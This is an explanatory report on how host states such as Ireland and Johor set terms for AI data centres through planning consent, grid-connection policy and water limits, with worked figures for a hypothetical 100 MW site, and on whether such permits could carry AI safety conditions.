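# Data-centre permits, grid access and water limits as conditions host states can impose on AI training

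## What a data centre needs from the state that hosts it

A data centre is a building, or a cluster of buildings, full of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. An AI data centre is a large one that houses the specialised chips companies need to train AI models. Like any big industrial site, it needs permission to build, a connection to the electricity grid and usually a supply of water, which only a government, or a company working under government rules, can provide. Several governments have started to ration these. Ireland sets terms for grid connections and the Malaysian state of Johor sets terms for water, in both cases to protect local supplies. A host state (the country, province or state where the data centre stands) might be able to use the same permissions to set safety terms for the AI itself, but this is an open question that depends a good deal on how the permissions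 work.

AI chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training produces a model or substantially improves one. The chips process a huge body of data and gradually adjust the numbers inside the model so that its outputs get better. One training run can keep thousands of chips busy for months. Inference runs the finished model to answer a request or carry out a task. The two look the same from outside the data centre, and an operator can often switch chips from one to the other. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, repeats an estimate that inference already makes up as much as 80% of AI's computing demand. If that is roughly right, a host state concerned only with training is looking for the smaller part of the load.

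### Why capacity comes in megawatts

The industry measures a data centre by the most power it can draw, because that limit determines how much equipment the site can support (Woodgate, *Data centres in Wales*, written for the Welsh Parliament, 2026). Floor space would be a poor measure because the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025 (International Energy Agency, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, April 2026). By 2027, one rack of servers, about the size of a large refrigerator, could have the same peak demand as 65 households.

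A data centre's size is usually given as its IT load, which is the power available to the computers alone, excluding cooling. The example from here on is a hypothetical site with an IT load of 100 megawatts (MW). If its computers ran at full power for all 8,760 hours of a year, they would use 876,000 megawatt-hours, or 0.88 terawatt-hours (TWh). Cooling and electrical losses add a share that varies with climate and design. If they add a fifth, the site needs 120 MW from the grid and uses about 1.05 TWh a year.

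For comparison, Woodgate puts the average "hyperscale" data centre, the kind that large cloud companies build, at 20 to 100 MW, and all the data centres in Wales together had 154 MW in 2024. The example is modest by the standards of new AI sites, though. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports 93 large "AI factories" with a combined projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, or about 540 MW each.

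The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, about 460 times as much as the imagined site. Consumption at AI-focused centres grew by 50% that year, against 17% for all data centres. In April 2026 the agency projected 950 TWh for 2030; by November its projection was roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The November figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, explains that this scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but excludes pledges with no firm policy behind them. It therefore doesn't account for restrictions that host states have yet to draft.

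### Builder, operator, AI developer and chip supplier

Training AI in a data centre involves four main roles. The builder applies for the permits and constructs the site. The operator runs it or sells its computing as a cloud service. The AI developer trains the model, often on rented computers, and the chip supplier provides the processors. Google can fill all four roles because it has its own data centres, models and chip designs.

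The roles often fall to companies from different countries. OpenAI, an American company, has signed a multi-year agreement for dedicated computing capacity at two sites in Malaysia, supplied by Firmus, an Australian company (Wang, 2026, *OpenAI taps Firmus for Malaysia data center capacity*). Malaysia is the host state, while the United States and Australia are the home states, where the companies have their headquarters. Other firms specialise in constructing the buildings. DayOne, based in Singapore, now has 30 billion ringgit of bank financing for data centres in Johor, and the latest half, worth about $3.7 billion, came from seven banks (Hsiao, 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*).

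A company like DayOne might build the 100-megawatt site, one like Firmus might operate it, and one like OpenAI might rent it, with Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, supplying the processors. The builder would hold the planning permission but might know nothing about the models, while the AI developer, which knows what it is training, may never have dealt with the host state's officials.

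The size of that gap depends on the rental arrangement. An August 2025 briefing from the House of Commons Library, the British parliament's research service, distinguished two kinds. In a co-location data centre, the landlord provides the building, power, cooling and security, and customers bring their own computers. In a co-hosting data centre, the landlord also owns the computers and sells their capacity as a service. A co-location landlord can read the electricity meter but has little reason to know what the customer's machines are computing. If a government placed a duty about models on the builder, the builder would have to pass it on through a chain of leases and service contracts to the company able to carry it out.

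### The permissions a project collects

A project usually begins with land, and in England the local planning authority normally decides whether a data centre can be built on it. The authority first considers whether a data centre is acceptable in that location. According to *Planning Data Centres in the UK*, a guide by the law firm Travers Smith, it weighs the local development plan, national planning policy and "any other material considerations". *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, November 2026), a Commons Library briefing, notes that English authorities must now give substantial weight to the national need for data centres, and that a builder can opt into a separate regime in which a minister decides. After the 2024 election, the housing secretary took over two applications for hyperscale centres that local authorities had blocked, and both were approved. Ministers cited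 the demand for capacity and the risk of losing the investment to other European markets, so the fear that a builder will go elsewhere already affects ordinary planning decisions.

A state can also revoke planning permission after granting it. Gowling WLG, another law firm, said the permission for a hyperscale site at Iver, west of London, was likely to be revoked because of a failure to secure and carry out environmental mitigations.

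The grid connection is often the slowest step. It consists of a contract, cables and transformers that let the site draw up to a stated amount of power, called its maximum import capacity. *Powering data centers in emerging markets* (Cornell, 2026), published by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reports that the wait for a connection reaches a decade in some advanced economies. Grid companies worry about how sharply the load fluctuates as well as its size. The IEA describes AI data centres whose server load repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second, which at the imagined site would mean a swing of 50 MW. The agency also observes that builders often ask for a bigger connection than they need at first and add servers over time. A grid company therefore has some room to release capacity in stages and set terms for each stage.

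A data centre may also need water for cooling. Some systems evaporate large amounts, while others recirculate the same water or use air. A site that takes water from a river or a borehole generally needs a licence. One that buys from the mains may not, but Squire Patton Boggs' guide to environmental permits, *AI data centres in the UK*, warns that planning authorities and water companies may still examine its supply and cooling design. Lord Vallance, a British minister, told parliament in August 2025 that planning should take full account of water scarcity (Parallel Parliament, *Data Centres*, 2025).

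Nearly every large data centre keeps standby generators for power cuts, and in Britain these may need permits for their exhaust. Some builders plan to run on their own gas turbines because they cannot wait for the grid. This partly frees them from the grid company's control, but it is expensive and the turbines also need permits. The IEA finds that reliable on-site gas power takes 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the site's demand, so the imagined site, which needs 120 MW, would have to install roughly 156 to 204 MW. When the agency checked by satellite, about a fifth of on-site gas projects in the United States had begun clearing land or building. The British government already makes access to power depend on conduct that has little to do with power. Under its voluntary "Data Centre Covenant", published in October 2026, data centres that the government judges "exceptionally strategic"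 may use on-site generation while they wait for a connection if they meet tests that include high environmental standards and investment in local skills.

Unlike everything above, tax incentives are something a project can do without. A host may waive import duty on servers, sales tax, or part of the tax on profits. Britain's designated AI Growth Zones, places where the government wants large AI sites, offer lower energy bills instead. Nobody has a right to such incentives, so they are probably the easiest place to attach an unusual condition. But a builder who dislikes the condition can turn down the incentive and build anyway.

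Foreign-investment approval may be the first permission needed, because a foreign company may have to obtain it before completing its purchase of the land or of a local firm. A national ministry or review board examines the buyer, usually on grounds of national security. Of all the permissions, this one comes closest to a check on who will use the site and for what. But it generally applies to ownership, so an AI developer that only rents computing may never be reviewed. Domestic builders do not need this approval either.

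The first four rows of the table follow English practice. The last two give the common pattern, and national laws vary widely.

| Permission | Who decides | When | What it controls | Can the host change it after construction? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land-use consent | Local planning authority, or a minister for some large projects | Before building starts | Location, size, use of the land, local effects | With difficulty. The authority can enforce existing conditions; new ones usually mean paying compensation |
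| Grid connection | Grid company, under a regulator's rules | Contract before or during construction; power at the end | Maximum import capacity and when the supply may drop | Partly, where the contract or the grid rules allow it |
| Water supply | Water company; environmental regulator for rivers and boreholes | Before cooling starts | Volume and source | Often for licences; for mains supply it depends on the contract and drought rules |
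| On-site generation | Environmental regulator, alongside planning consent | Before the generators run | Emissions and, often, running hours | Yes, the regulator can review and vary the permit |
| Tax incentives | Finance ministry, tax authority or investment agency | Usually before the company commits its money | Cost of the project | Yes, if the terms provide for withdrawal |
| Foreign-investment approval | National ministry or review board | Usually before a purchase completes | Who may own the site, and on what terms | Mostly by enforcing conditions set at approval |

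The planning authority can stop a project outright, but its power is greatest before the data centre is built. The grid company and the environmental regulator continue to deal with the site after that, and a training run may begin years after the planners have finished their work.

### A local permit and a condition about models

Almost everything that governments now demand through these permissions is a resource condition, meaning a term about power, water, land or local cost. For the imagined site, such a condition might limit its draw to 120 MW and require it to cut demand when the grid is short. A safety condition would concern the models. It might require the AI developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, or to report any training run that uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations, known as a compute threshold. Could a permission that exists for local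 reasons also carry a safety condition?

Existing permits give a state little basis for imposing conditions on AI training. Squire Patton Boggs notes that Britain has no single environmental permit for a data centre, and that the data centre itself may not be the activity the law regulates. Permits cover backup power, cooling, drainage and fuel storage, so officials at the imagined site would have records of the generator exhaust but not of the computing.

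A host state might still want a say over the safety of the AI trained there. It supplies the land and the electricity, while the limits on what the model may do come from the AI developer and perhaps from the developer's home state. There are few permanent jobs. Clark and colleagues cite a £10 billion campus at Blyth, in north-east England, that should directly create 400 full-time jobs on site, or one for every £25 million. Some of the risk is local, because data centres have already become targets in conflict zones, as the IEA notes. People living nearby have also begun to object. *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data center build-out* (Jim and Azhar, 2026) describes protests over a complex in Johor as the first of their kind in Malaysia. Adam Price, the Welsh minister responsible for the economy and energy, has said of data centres that "we don't just want to host hard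 infrastructure". He was asking for economic benefit, but a government with that view could also ask for a say over safety.

This argument has a gap, because a model that helps someone attack hospitals or power stations could harm people anywhere. A country that hosts no data centres is as exposed as one that hosts fifty. For that kind of harm, hosting mainly gives a country legal power over one of the places where companies make the models. The House of Commons Library lists a similar power, the ability to regulate data centres, among the reasons to have them at home. Its examples are cybersecurity and environmental impact, which concern the building and its systems, so extending the reason to model safety would be a considerable stretch.

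There are obvious objections to using a building permit to regulate AI training. Planning officers know about traffic and noise, but few could judge a safety test. They would also have to write the condition before anyone had designed the model it was meant to govern. Once the model was finished, its developer could copy the files to another country and run it there, out of the host's reach. The training can move as well. Cornell writes that when Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, builders turned to Johor, just across the border.

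Some of these objections apply more to some permissions than others. A specialist agency could judge the tests for the planners, and bad timing is less of a problem for a grid contract or generator permit that the host can reopen than for a planning consent. A finished model can be copied whichever permission the host uses, so a host that wants to influence the model must do so before or during training.

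## Grid connections: how Ireland restricted data centres and then set terms

Ireland first restricted grid connections for data centres, then required new data centres to bring their own power. Data centres used 5% of the country's metered electricity in 2015, 21% in 2023 and 23% in 2025, according to the CSO, the national statistics office. They now use more than all of Ireland's urban households combined (18%), and they account for about three-quarters of the growth in electricity consumption between 2015 and 2025. Their share is much lower elsewhere in Europe. *Re-balancing the digital bargain*, an analysis by the Irish law firm Philip Lee, cites European Commission estimates for 2022 of 18% in Ireland, 5.2% in the Netherlands and 3% in Germany.

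The Irish grid is also small. Peak demand for the whole island is about 7.5 gigawatts (GW), and its only links to other power systems are direct-current cables, so a sudden change in load disturbs it more than it would a large continental grid. EirGrid, which runs the high-voltage transmission network, explains in its *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) that so many data centres could still connect because Dublin had spare capacity. In the 1980s, two 400-kilovolt lines from the Moneypoint power station on the west coast gave the capital far more capacity than it then needed. Data centres used that spare capacity, which EirGrid now describes as largely exhausted.

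### The 2021 direction and the halt that followed

In June 2021 Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), consulted on how to handle data centres' applications to connect to the grid. Silicon Republic's *New directions for grid operators on data centre applications* listed three options: take no action, which would lead to shortages; pause new construction; or give the grid companies criteria for judging applications. The CRU chose the criteria. According to Philip Lee, it rejected a formal moratorium because that would have gone against government policy.

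The regulator issued direction CRU/21/124 on 23 November 2021, after advice from EirGrid (Oireachtas 2024, an Irish parliamentary record). The direction required EirGrid and ESB Networks, the company that runs the lower-voltage distribution network, to consider whether a proposed site was in a constrained part of the grid, meaning one with too little spare capacity. They also had to consider whether the applicant could match its demand with dispatchable generation or storage, such as a gas turbine or a battery, which the grid can call on when it needs power, and whether the applicant could cut its consumption when supplies were short.

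Grid companies could offer a data centre a connection only if it was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. This was not a ban, but most builders wanted to be in Dublin, where the system had the least spare capacity. Mondaq's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, a briefing by the law firm William Fry, concludes that the criteria amounted to a de facto moratorium. The Irish Times' *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy* (2026) uses the same phrase for the period.

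The rules also stayed unsettled for four years. DLA Piper (2026) lists a call for evidence in 2022, a review of the responses in 2023, a consultation in 2024 and a proposed decision in February 2025. During this period, the regulator also told the grid companies to consider new applicants' emissions. A builder planning a site in 2022 could not know what it would have to offer when the grid company reached its application.

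So a regulator can stop an industry growing in a particular place without declaring a ban, provided the criteria leave enough to the grid company's judgement. This is convenient for the regulator but does little to change how the industry behaves. A builder in Dublin had little reason to offer anything in return for a connection if it was unlikely to get one regardless.

### Why consumption kept rising

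Consumption nearly doubled in the four years after the direction. The volumes and shares below are the CSO's; the annual growth follows from them.

| Year | Data centre consumption (GWh) | Share of Irish consumption | Growth on the year before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 3,030 | 11% | 22% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 14% | 32% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 18% | 31% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 21% | 20% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 22% | 10% |
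| 2025 | 7,663 | 23% | 10% |

Electricity consumption by customers other than data centres rose by 2% in 2025. EirGrid has warned that Ireland needs more capacity to meet demand between 2026 and 2028, according to The Journal's *'Potentially challenging situation' in meeting Ireland's electricity demand* (2026).

Contracts that the grid companies had already signed are probably the main explanation. EirGrid counts 2 GW of contracted data centres. ESB Networks' *Review of Large Energy Users Connection Policy* gives a higher total, with about 2,000 MW on the transmission network and more than 440 MW on the distribution network. The sites' annual consumption of 7,663 GWh is an average draw of about 875 MW, less than half of even EirGrid's lower figure. The increase since 2021 accounts for 417 MW of that draw, well within the contracted capacity.

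This doesn't prove that old contracts explain all of the growth, because the CSO's figures for 2025 do not separate older sites from newer ones. Echo Live's *Data centres increased electricity consumption by 30% in 2022* reported that, according to the CSO, existing data centres were using more power that year and new ones were joining the grid. But given how long construction takes, a new site in 2022 would almost certainly have had its contract before the November 2021 direction.

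A forecast by EirGrid points the same way. The CRU cites its projection, based only on demand already under contract, that data centres will go from 9.4 TWh in 2025 to 14.6 TWh in 2034. At that point they would use 31% of the country's electricity without a single new contract. (The 9.4 TWh is well above the 7.7 TWh that the CSO measured for 2025. Either the sites are filling up more slowly than EirGrid expected or the two bodies are counting different things.)

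The 2021 direction may have slowed the growth in data centres' electricity use. Their annual consumption rose by 1,261 GWh in 2022 but by only 690 GWh in 2025. It is hard to say how much of the slowdown came from the direction, because so much contracted capacity is still unused. Its main effect should appear later, as projects that never got a contract fail to open.

A connection contract covers an amount of power but does not specify which computers use it. An operator in Dublin could replace ordinary servers with AI chips without applying for a new connection, as long as it stayed within its maximum import capacity. If the CRU had attached a safety condition to new connections in 2021, the condition would not have applied to most of the 2 GW, including any part that operators later used for training.

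### The terms of the 2025 connection policy

On 12 December 2025 the CRU replaced its 2021 direction with the Large Energy Users Connection Policy (CRU/2025236). Despite its name, the policy covers only data centres. It applies to new connections and to existing sites that ask for more capacity. EirGrid continues to apply the 2021 direction to applications it received before the decision.

The policy bases what a site must provide on its maximum import capacity, measured in megavolt-amperes (MVA). For a data centre, one MVA is close to one megawatt. The table is based on two law firms' summaries, Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025) and Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision*.

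| Maximum import capacity | Generation or storage | Renewable supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1 MVA | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 MVA to just under 10 MVA | A generating unit behind the site's own meter, covering its full import capacity | At least 80% of annual demand |
| 10 MVA and above | Dispatchable generation or storage on site or nearby, with its own meter and grid connection, covering the full import capacity | At least 80% of annual demand |

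William Fry notes that the lowest limit applies to the data centre as a whole, so a builder should not be able to avoid it by splitting a large site into small connections. Even the smallest sites can be refused a connection if they are in a constrained area.

For large sites, the generation has to be "electrically close" to the data centre, preferably at the same point on the grid. The builder can own the plant or contract with another company, and several data centres may be able to share one. The plant must sell into the wholesale electricity market and be able to run whenever the market needs it, apart from routine maintenance, which rules out the usual standby diesel generators. The aim is for a new data centre to add as much to the supply of electricity as it adds to demand when power is scarce.

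The sizing rule uses "de-rated" capacity, which is lower than a power plant's full output because the plant may be out of service when grid planners need it. Planners reduce the figure for a battery further if it would run empty during a long shortage. The de-rated total must at least equal the site's maximum import capacity for as long as the connection lasts. A site can build up in stages, but it cannot draw its full power until the matching plant is running.

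In return, a site that complies is exempt from the separate rules on mandatory demand curtailment, which let the grid company order large customers to cut their use in an emergency. Ireland pays power plants to be available through a capacity market, where a new plant can normally get a ten-year contract, but a plant attached to a new data centre can bid for only one year at a time. Matheson considers this a disadvantage against other generators, and Philip Lee warns that data centres may pass more of the cost on to their customers. An AI developer renting computing in Ireland could therefore end up helping to pay for the data centre's power plant.

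A separate rule requires at least 80% of the site's annual demand to come from additional renewable generation in the Republic of Ireland. To keep builders from buying up the output of existing wind farms, the CRU excludes projects that have had a contract under the state's support schemes. A builder can develop its own wind or solar farm or sign a long-term agreement to buy power from someone else's. Because the test is annual, the site can draw on gas-fired power through a still week in January and offset it with renewable generation in March.

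Builders have six years from the day a site first takes power to reach the 80% renewable target. They must show the grid company a credible plan when they apply and report progress every year. If a site misses the target, or its matching plant falls short, the grid company can reduce the site's maximum import capacity. It can also make the connection "non-firm", meaning the site may lose supply when the network is under strain. Matheson expects such penalties to be temporary, though the policy does not say so.

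The regulator writes the rules and the grid companies apply them. The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025) reports that EirGrid and ESB Networks have the final say on whether the local network can take a connection. If they find that it can't, the application ends. They must give objective reasons for a refusal, since EU law limits the grounds on which a grid company may refuse.

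These terms are demanding, but they all concern electricity. According to Philip Lee, the CRU based the 80% rule on its statutory duty to take account of renewable energy policy, and maintained that it could not lawfully use connection policy to cap emissions. If it cannot cap emissions, it almost certainly cannot set conditions on AI models either, unless parliament changes the law.

### The policy applied to a 100-megawatt site

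The imagined site needs 120 MW from the grid, which puts it far above the 10 MVA limit.

The data centre first needs matching generation or storage with a de-rated capacity of 120 MW. If, for illustration, the capacity market counted a gas plant at 90% of its full output, the builder would need 120 ÷ 0.9, or about 133 MW of gas. If it counted a battery at 40%, the builder would need 300 MW of batteries. The real percentages are those in the latest auction documents when the builder applies for planning permission for the plant.

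The policy also requires renewables to supply 80% of the electricity used. If the computers run at an average of 80% of full load, they use 100 MW × 0.8 × 8,760 hours, or about 701 GWh a year, of which renewables must supply 561 GWh. A megawatt of wind power with a capacity factor of 30%, meaning it produces 30% of its theoretical maximum over a year, generates 2,628 MWh annually. The computers alone would therefore need about 213 MW of new wind farms.

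The rule, however, covers the whole site's demand. With the extra fifth for cooling and losses, annual use is 841 GWh, the renewable requirement is 673 GWh and the builder needs about 256 MW of wind. Arthur Cox notes that some of this wind capacity can count towards the matching plant after de-rating, but it counts for little because the wind may not be blowing when the grid is short of power.

To run 100 MW of computers, a developer has to build or contract for well over 300 MW of infrastructure, and each piece needs planning permission. The law firm Philip Lee thinks the main challenge will be signing large, long-term purchase agreements with Irish renewable projects that can get finance and permission in time, because the state's support scheme competes for the same projects. The firm says the policy may make some marginal data centres unviable.

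The generation rule is easier for the state to enforce than the renewable rule. The builder has to satisfy the generation rule before it gets its full power, so the grid company can enforce it by withholding that power. The renewable rule relies on a promise, and the grid company would have to take power away from a working data centre to enforce it. A site could also help produce several generations of AI models before a safety condition with the same six-year grace period took full effect.

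### Where a new site could connect

Whether anyone can use this route depends on the network. In May 2026 EirGrid published its procedure for applicants, *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy Version 3*, along with an overview of constrained areas. According to William Fry, EirGrid wants a valid planning application for the data centre before the pre-application stage begins. McCann FitzGerald's *Storm in a DCCOPP* adds that before the builder can accept a connection offer, it needs full planning permission and the period for challenging that permission in court must have ended.

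Every large data centre must now bring a generator, but EirGrid says it cannot connect more generators to the existing 220 and 110 kilovolt networks around Dublin until it has built new 400 kilovolt lines. When a fault causes a short circuit, nearby generators feed current into it, and the circuit breakers have to be strong enough to interrupt that current. The possible fault currents around Dublin are already too high. EirGrid therefore treats greater Dublin as fully constrained, and according to Matheson, 97% of Ireland's data centres are in the city.

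EirGrid estimates that there is room for perhaps 50 to 100 MW each in Galway, Limerick and Cork. Even there, it advises builders to assume that many substations cannot take new connections until the mid-2030s. The imagined site needs 120 MW, which is more than the estimate for any of the three. EirGrid thinks the final assessment could allow more where the renewable plant connects at the same point. If the site first took power in 2035, it would have until 2041 to meet the renewable rule in full.

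Prospective data centres could want another 5.8 GW, according to a market survey by the electricity and gas network companies reported in The Irish Times' *New data centres may need additional electricity supply* (2025). At an average load of 80%, they would use about 41 TWh a year, more than the 33 TWh that all of Ireland consumed in 2025. The survey figure measures interest rather than firm plans. Hannah Daly, professor of sustainable energy at University College Cork, co-wrote a working paper that cautions against reading it as a forecast, according to The Irish Times' *Data centre electricity demand could exceed power usage of entire country* (2026). Still, EirGrid's estimate of 150 to 300 MW would meet only 3% to 5% of the 5.8 GW.

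Philip Lee calls the new policy "comparatively permissive" because it contains no categorical moratorium. That is right on paper, but a builder who wants a large connection before the mid-2030s may see little difference from the old regime. The industry is still complaining. The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (2026) reports that connection delays are deterring developers, and quotes a lobbyist who thinks the "stroke of a pen" could solve the problem. The conditions could be changed that way, but the lines would still have to be built.

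A state can attach conditions to a grid connection only if it can supply one. Scarcity gives Ireland a long queue of applicants who would accept many conditions to get connected, but the country has very little capacity to offer them for the next several years. That might change if the government's January 2026 Large Energy User Action Plan works. The plan would place very large users beside renewable generation in "green energy parks", mostly from 2030 onwards, and the new contracts for those parks could include conditions.

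### Gas as a way round the grid

A builder who cannot get an electricity connection may still be able to get a gas connection and run its own power plant off the grid. The industry calls this an "islanded" data centre. The 2025 policy restates the government's position that islanded sites running mainly on fossil fuels are not in line with national policy. But Matheson points out that the policy sets no particular requirements for gas connections, so the government's disapproval was the only obstacle.

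Many builders who connect to the grid will probably use gas too, choosing turbines for their matching plant because a battery has to be much larger to earn the same de-rated capacity. EirGrid does not expect data centres under the new policy to worsen the shortage of generating capacity, because they bring their own, but some of the burden of supplying them falls on the gas system instead.

In a consultation that ran until 5 August 2026, the regulator (CRU, 2026) warned that new large industrial users, primarily data centres and power stations, could soon have a major impact on the gas system. It proposed that new industrial customers with peak gas demand above 50 megawatts (MW) would have to accept an interruptible supply, which the network company can cut off in a shortage. The imagined site would be far over that limit, because a plant producing 120 MW of electricity at 45% efficiency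 burns about 267 MW of gas.

The proposal exempts gas-fired generators that take part in the wholesale electricity market. A grid-connected data centre's matching plant has to take part in that market, so the exemption as worded would cover it, but not an islanded plant. The proposal therefore seems to have the most effect on builders who are trying to avoid the electricity rules, though it does not change their statutory right to a gas connection.

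In September the regulator, the CRU, published figures showing that just 17 planned data centres would need as much gas as six large gas-fired power stations or 2.6 million homes, according to The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026). The expansion would also make it hard to find enough gas in extreme cold. The same report describes the arrangement as cheaper gas in exchange for possible interruptions. An AI developer might well accept that for training. Developers save copies of a half-finished model as they go, so they would lose days of work in a power cut, whereas a company running a service for customers would lose the service.

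Ireland had one advantage in closing this route: the same body, the CRU, regulates electricity and gas, so it could still set conditions for builders who moved from one network to the other. In a country with separate regulators, or where a safety condition appeared only in the electricity contract, a builder might avoid the condition just by switching to gas.

### Reaching the sites already connected

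Data centres could account for about 35% of Irish electricity demand by 2035, an Oireachtas committee heard in September 2026 (The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026)). EirGrid projects that existing contracts alone will bring the share to 31% in 2034. The two figures may rest on different assumptions, so the gap between them does not measure what new sites will add. Still, most of Ireland's data centre load in the mid-2030s seems likely to come from sites that never had to meet the 2025 conditions.

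When a fault makes the grid's voltage dip, many data centres switch almost instantly to backup power to protect their equipment. This leaves the grid with more generation than demand, which shifts its frequency. The transmission companies for Ireland and Northern Ireland have calculated that a sudden loss of more than 900 MW of demand would put the system at risk, according to Arthur Cox's *Energy update new requirements for transmission connected demand facilities* (2026). All the data centres in the Republic together drew about that much on average in 2025.

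The grid companies' remedy is to change the Grid Code, the technical rules for everyone who uses the transmission network. Existing data centres would have to comply too, and William Fry reports a proposal to give them two years to upgrade. A host state can therefore impose new duties on sites that are already connected, without changing their contracts, by putting those duties in rules that apply to every user. The grid companies can justify this change because the way one data centre operates could cause a blackout for everyone else. A duty to test AI models would need a different justification and probably a different set of rules.

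## Water and site approval: the rules in Johor

The government of Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, controls data centres mainly by deciding which sites may go ahead and how much mains water each one gets. Builders must satisfy a state committee before they can get planning permission, and in November 2025 Johor stopped approving some types of data centre because of the water they supposedly use. Johor's rules leave more to officials' judgement than Ireland's do, and some of the figures behind them are inconsistent.

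### How cooling uses water

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat. Many data centres remove this heat with cooling towers, where some of the water evaporates and carries it away. Evaporating a litre of water absorbs about 0.67 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of heat, so a site that relied on evaporation alone would need about 1.5 litres for every kWh its computers used. In practice it needs somewhat more, because the operator has to flush out minerals that build up in the remaining water.

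Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of litres a site uses per kWh of computing load. Johor's limit is 1.8, the same as Singapore's, according to Mohamad Fazli Mohamad Salleh, the state councillor for public works, in Bernama's *Johor Data Centre Projects To Undergo Rigorous Assessment Before Approval* (2026). That is close to what a well-run cooling tower uses anyway. If the computers at the imagined 100 MW site ran at full power, the limit would allow:

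100,000 kW × 24 hours × 1.8 litres per kWh = 4.32 million litres a day

The trade publication w.media gives a similar estimate, 4.16 million litres for a site of this size, in *Stressing over Johor's 'water stress'*.

Because WUE is a ratio, a large site can meet the limit comfortably and still use a lot of water. A 500 MW site with a WUE of 0.9 would use 10.8 million litres a day. Fazli says meeting the limit does not guarantee approval, which also depends on whether the area has enough water.

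Builders can choose cooling that evaporates little or no water. Systems that pipe liquid directly to the chips, or immerse the servers in it, have a WUE of 0.05 to 0.2 by Fazli's figures. At that rate, the imagined site would need 120,000 to 480,000 litres a day. Some air-cooled data centres need water only for toilets and kitchens.

Cooling without evaporation usually takes more electricity. The heat has to pass into the outdoor air, which is hot all year in Johor, so conventional air cooling relies on compressors. Suppose this adds 10 MW to the imagined site's load. Over a year the operator would use an extra 87.6 gigawatt-hours to save about 1.58 million cubic metres of water, or roughly 55 kWh per cubic metre. Desalinating seawater takes about 3 to 4 kWh per cubic metre. On those assumptions, desalination would take much less energy than avoiding evaporation, which lends some support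 to a suggestion in The Star's *Experts* (2026) that Johor move data centres to the coast and supply them from desalination plants.

Liquid cooling can reduce the electricity penalty, because liquid that leaves the chips hotter than the outdoor air can lose some or all of its heat without compressors. The equipment costs more, and w.media's *How Johor deals with thirsty data centers* notes that refitting an older site adds to the cost. But densely packed AI servers often need liquid cooling anyway. Builders of new AI sites may therefore find Johor's water limit easier to meet than builders of ordinary data centres do, and threatening to withhold water gives a state little leverage over builders who need very little of it.

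### How the committee vets a project

Johor formed its Data Centre Development Coordination Committee, which brings together 20 state and federal agencies, on 29 April 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output* (2026). It began vetting applications that June, Saieed (2024) reported in The Straits Times, and over the next five months it rejected four of 14, all from foreign operators. Lee Ting Han, the committee's vice-chairman, said in New Straits Times' *Johor rejects 30 per cent of data centre bids* (2024) that the operators had mostly failed to show how they would reduce their water and energy use. Malay Mail quotes him as saying that some had also chosen sites without adequate utilities, which could have strained the local water supply.

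A new application goes through five stages, listed in The Iskandarian's *Johor Limits Approval of Data Centres*: screening, a technical committee, the full coordinating committee, the state planning committee and the local council, which gives the final approval. Officials look at six things:

- water and electricity use
- environmental impact
- efficiency in using water and power
- access to fibre-optic cables
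- water-saving cooling
- alternative sources of water

The site must also be in a designated industrial zone. None of the listed requirements concerns what the computers do. But the committee's chairman, Mohd Jafni Md Shukor, also has a much broader test. He says the committee won't approve any application that does not "add value to Johor", a ground on which an Irish grid company could hardly refuse a connection.

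Johor seems to reject few data-centre projects outright. It had approved 51 by November 2025, of which 17 were operating and 11 were under construction. (The Sun's *Johor approves 42 data centre projects in Q2 2025* appears to report a running total, since Johor approved only 23 projects in 2025 up to November.) The state has been much stricter about water. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (2026), 19 data centres applied for 73 million litres a day of treated water, the kind households drink, and got 21 million, less than a third of what they asked for.

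The builder then has to find other water or change its cooling. Berita Harian's *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus* (2026) reports that Fazli told operators who needed more water to get it from Johor Special Water, which supplies non-drinking water. W.media reports that this company and Indah Water Konsortium, which treats sewage, supply data centres with 12 million litres a day from 13 sewage treatment plants. At a WUE of 1.8, this would cool about 280 MW of computers. Parliament heard that some data centres have bought water and brought it in by tanker. The Iskandarian reports that new sites must use reclaimed water instead of the public supply, but this can't yet apply to every data centre, because all 19 operating centres still get treated water from two plants on the Johor River.

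AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), a reprint of Jim and Azhar's report, says new projects in Johor must also show where their power will come from and that renewable energy is increasingly a prerequisite for approval. ZDATA, a Chinese operator that cools its site only with treated wastewater, was finalising a renewable energy deal with Tenaga Nasional, the national electricity company. Bridge Data Centres said solar power already supplied more than half of its electricity in the state. Johor seems to leave the required share of renewable energy to negotiation, whereas builders in Ireland have a fixed target of 80%.

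### The restrictions of November 2025

Johor announced two restrictions within about a week, after a bad year for its water supply. The Star's experts counted two major disruptions in 2025, which affected more than a million people. One happened in early November, when a sand-mining accident closed four water facilities, according to AsiaNews' *Johor State halts development of water-based data centres until 2027*.

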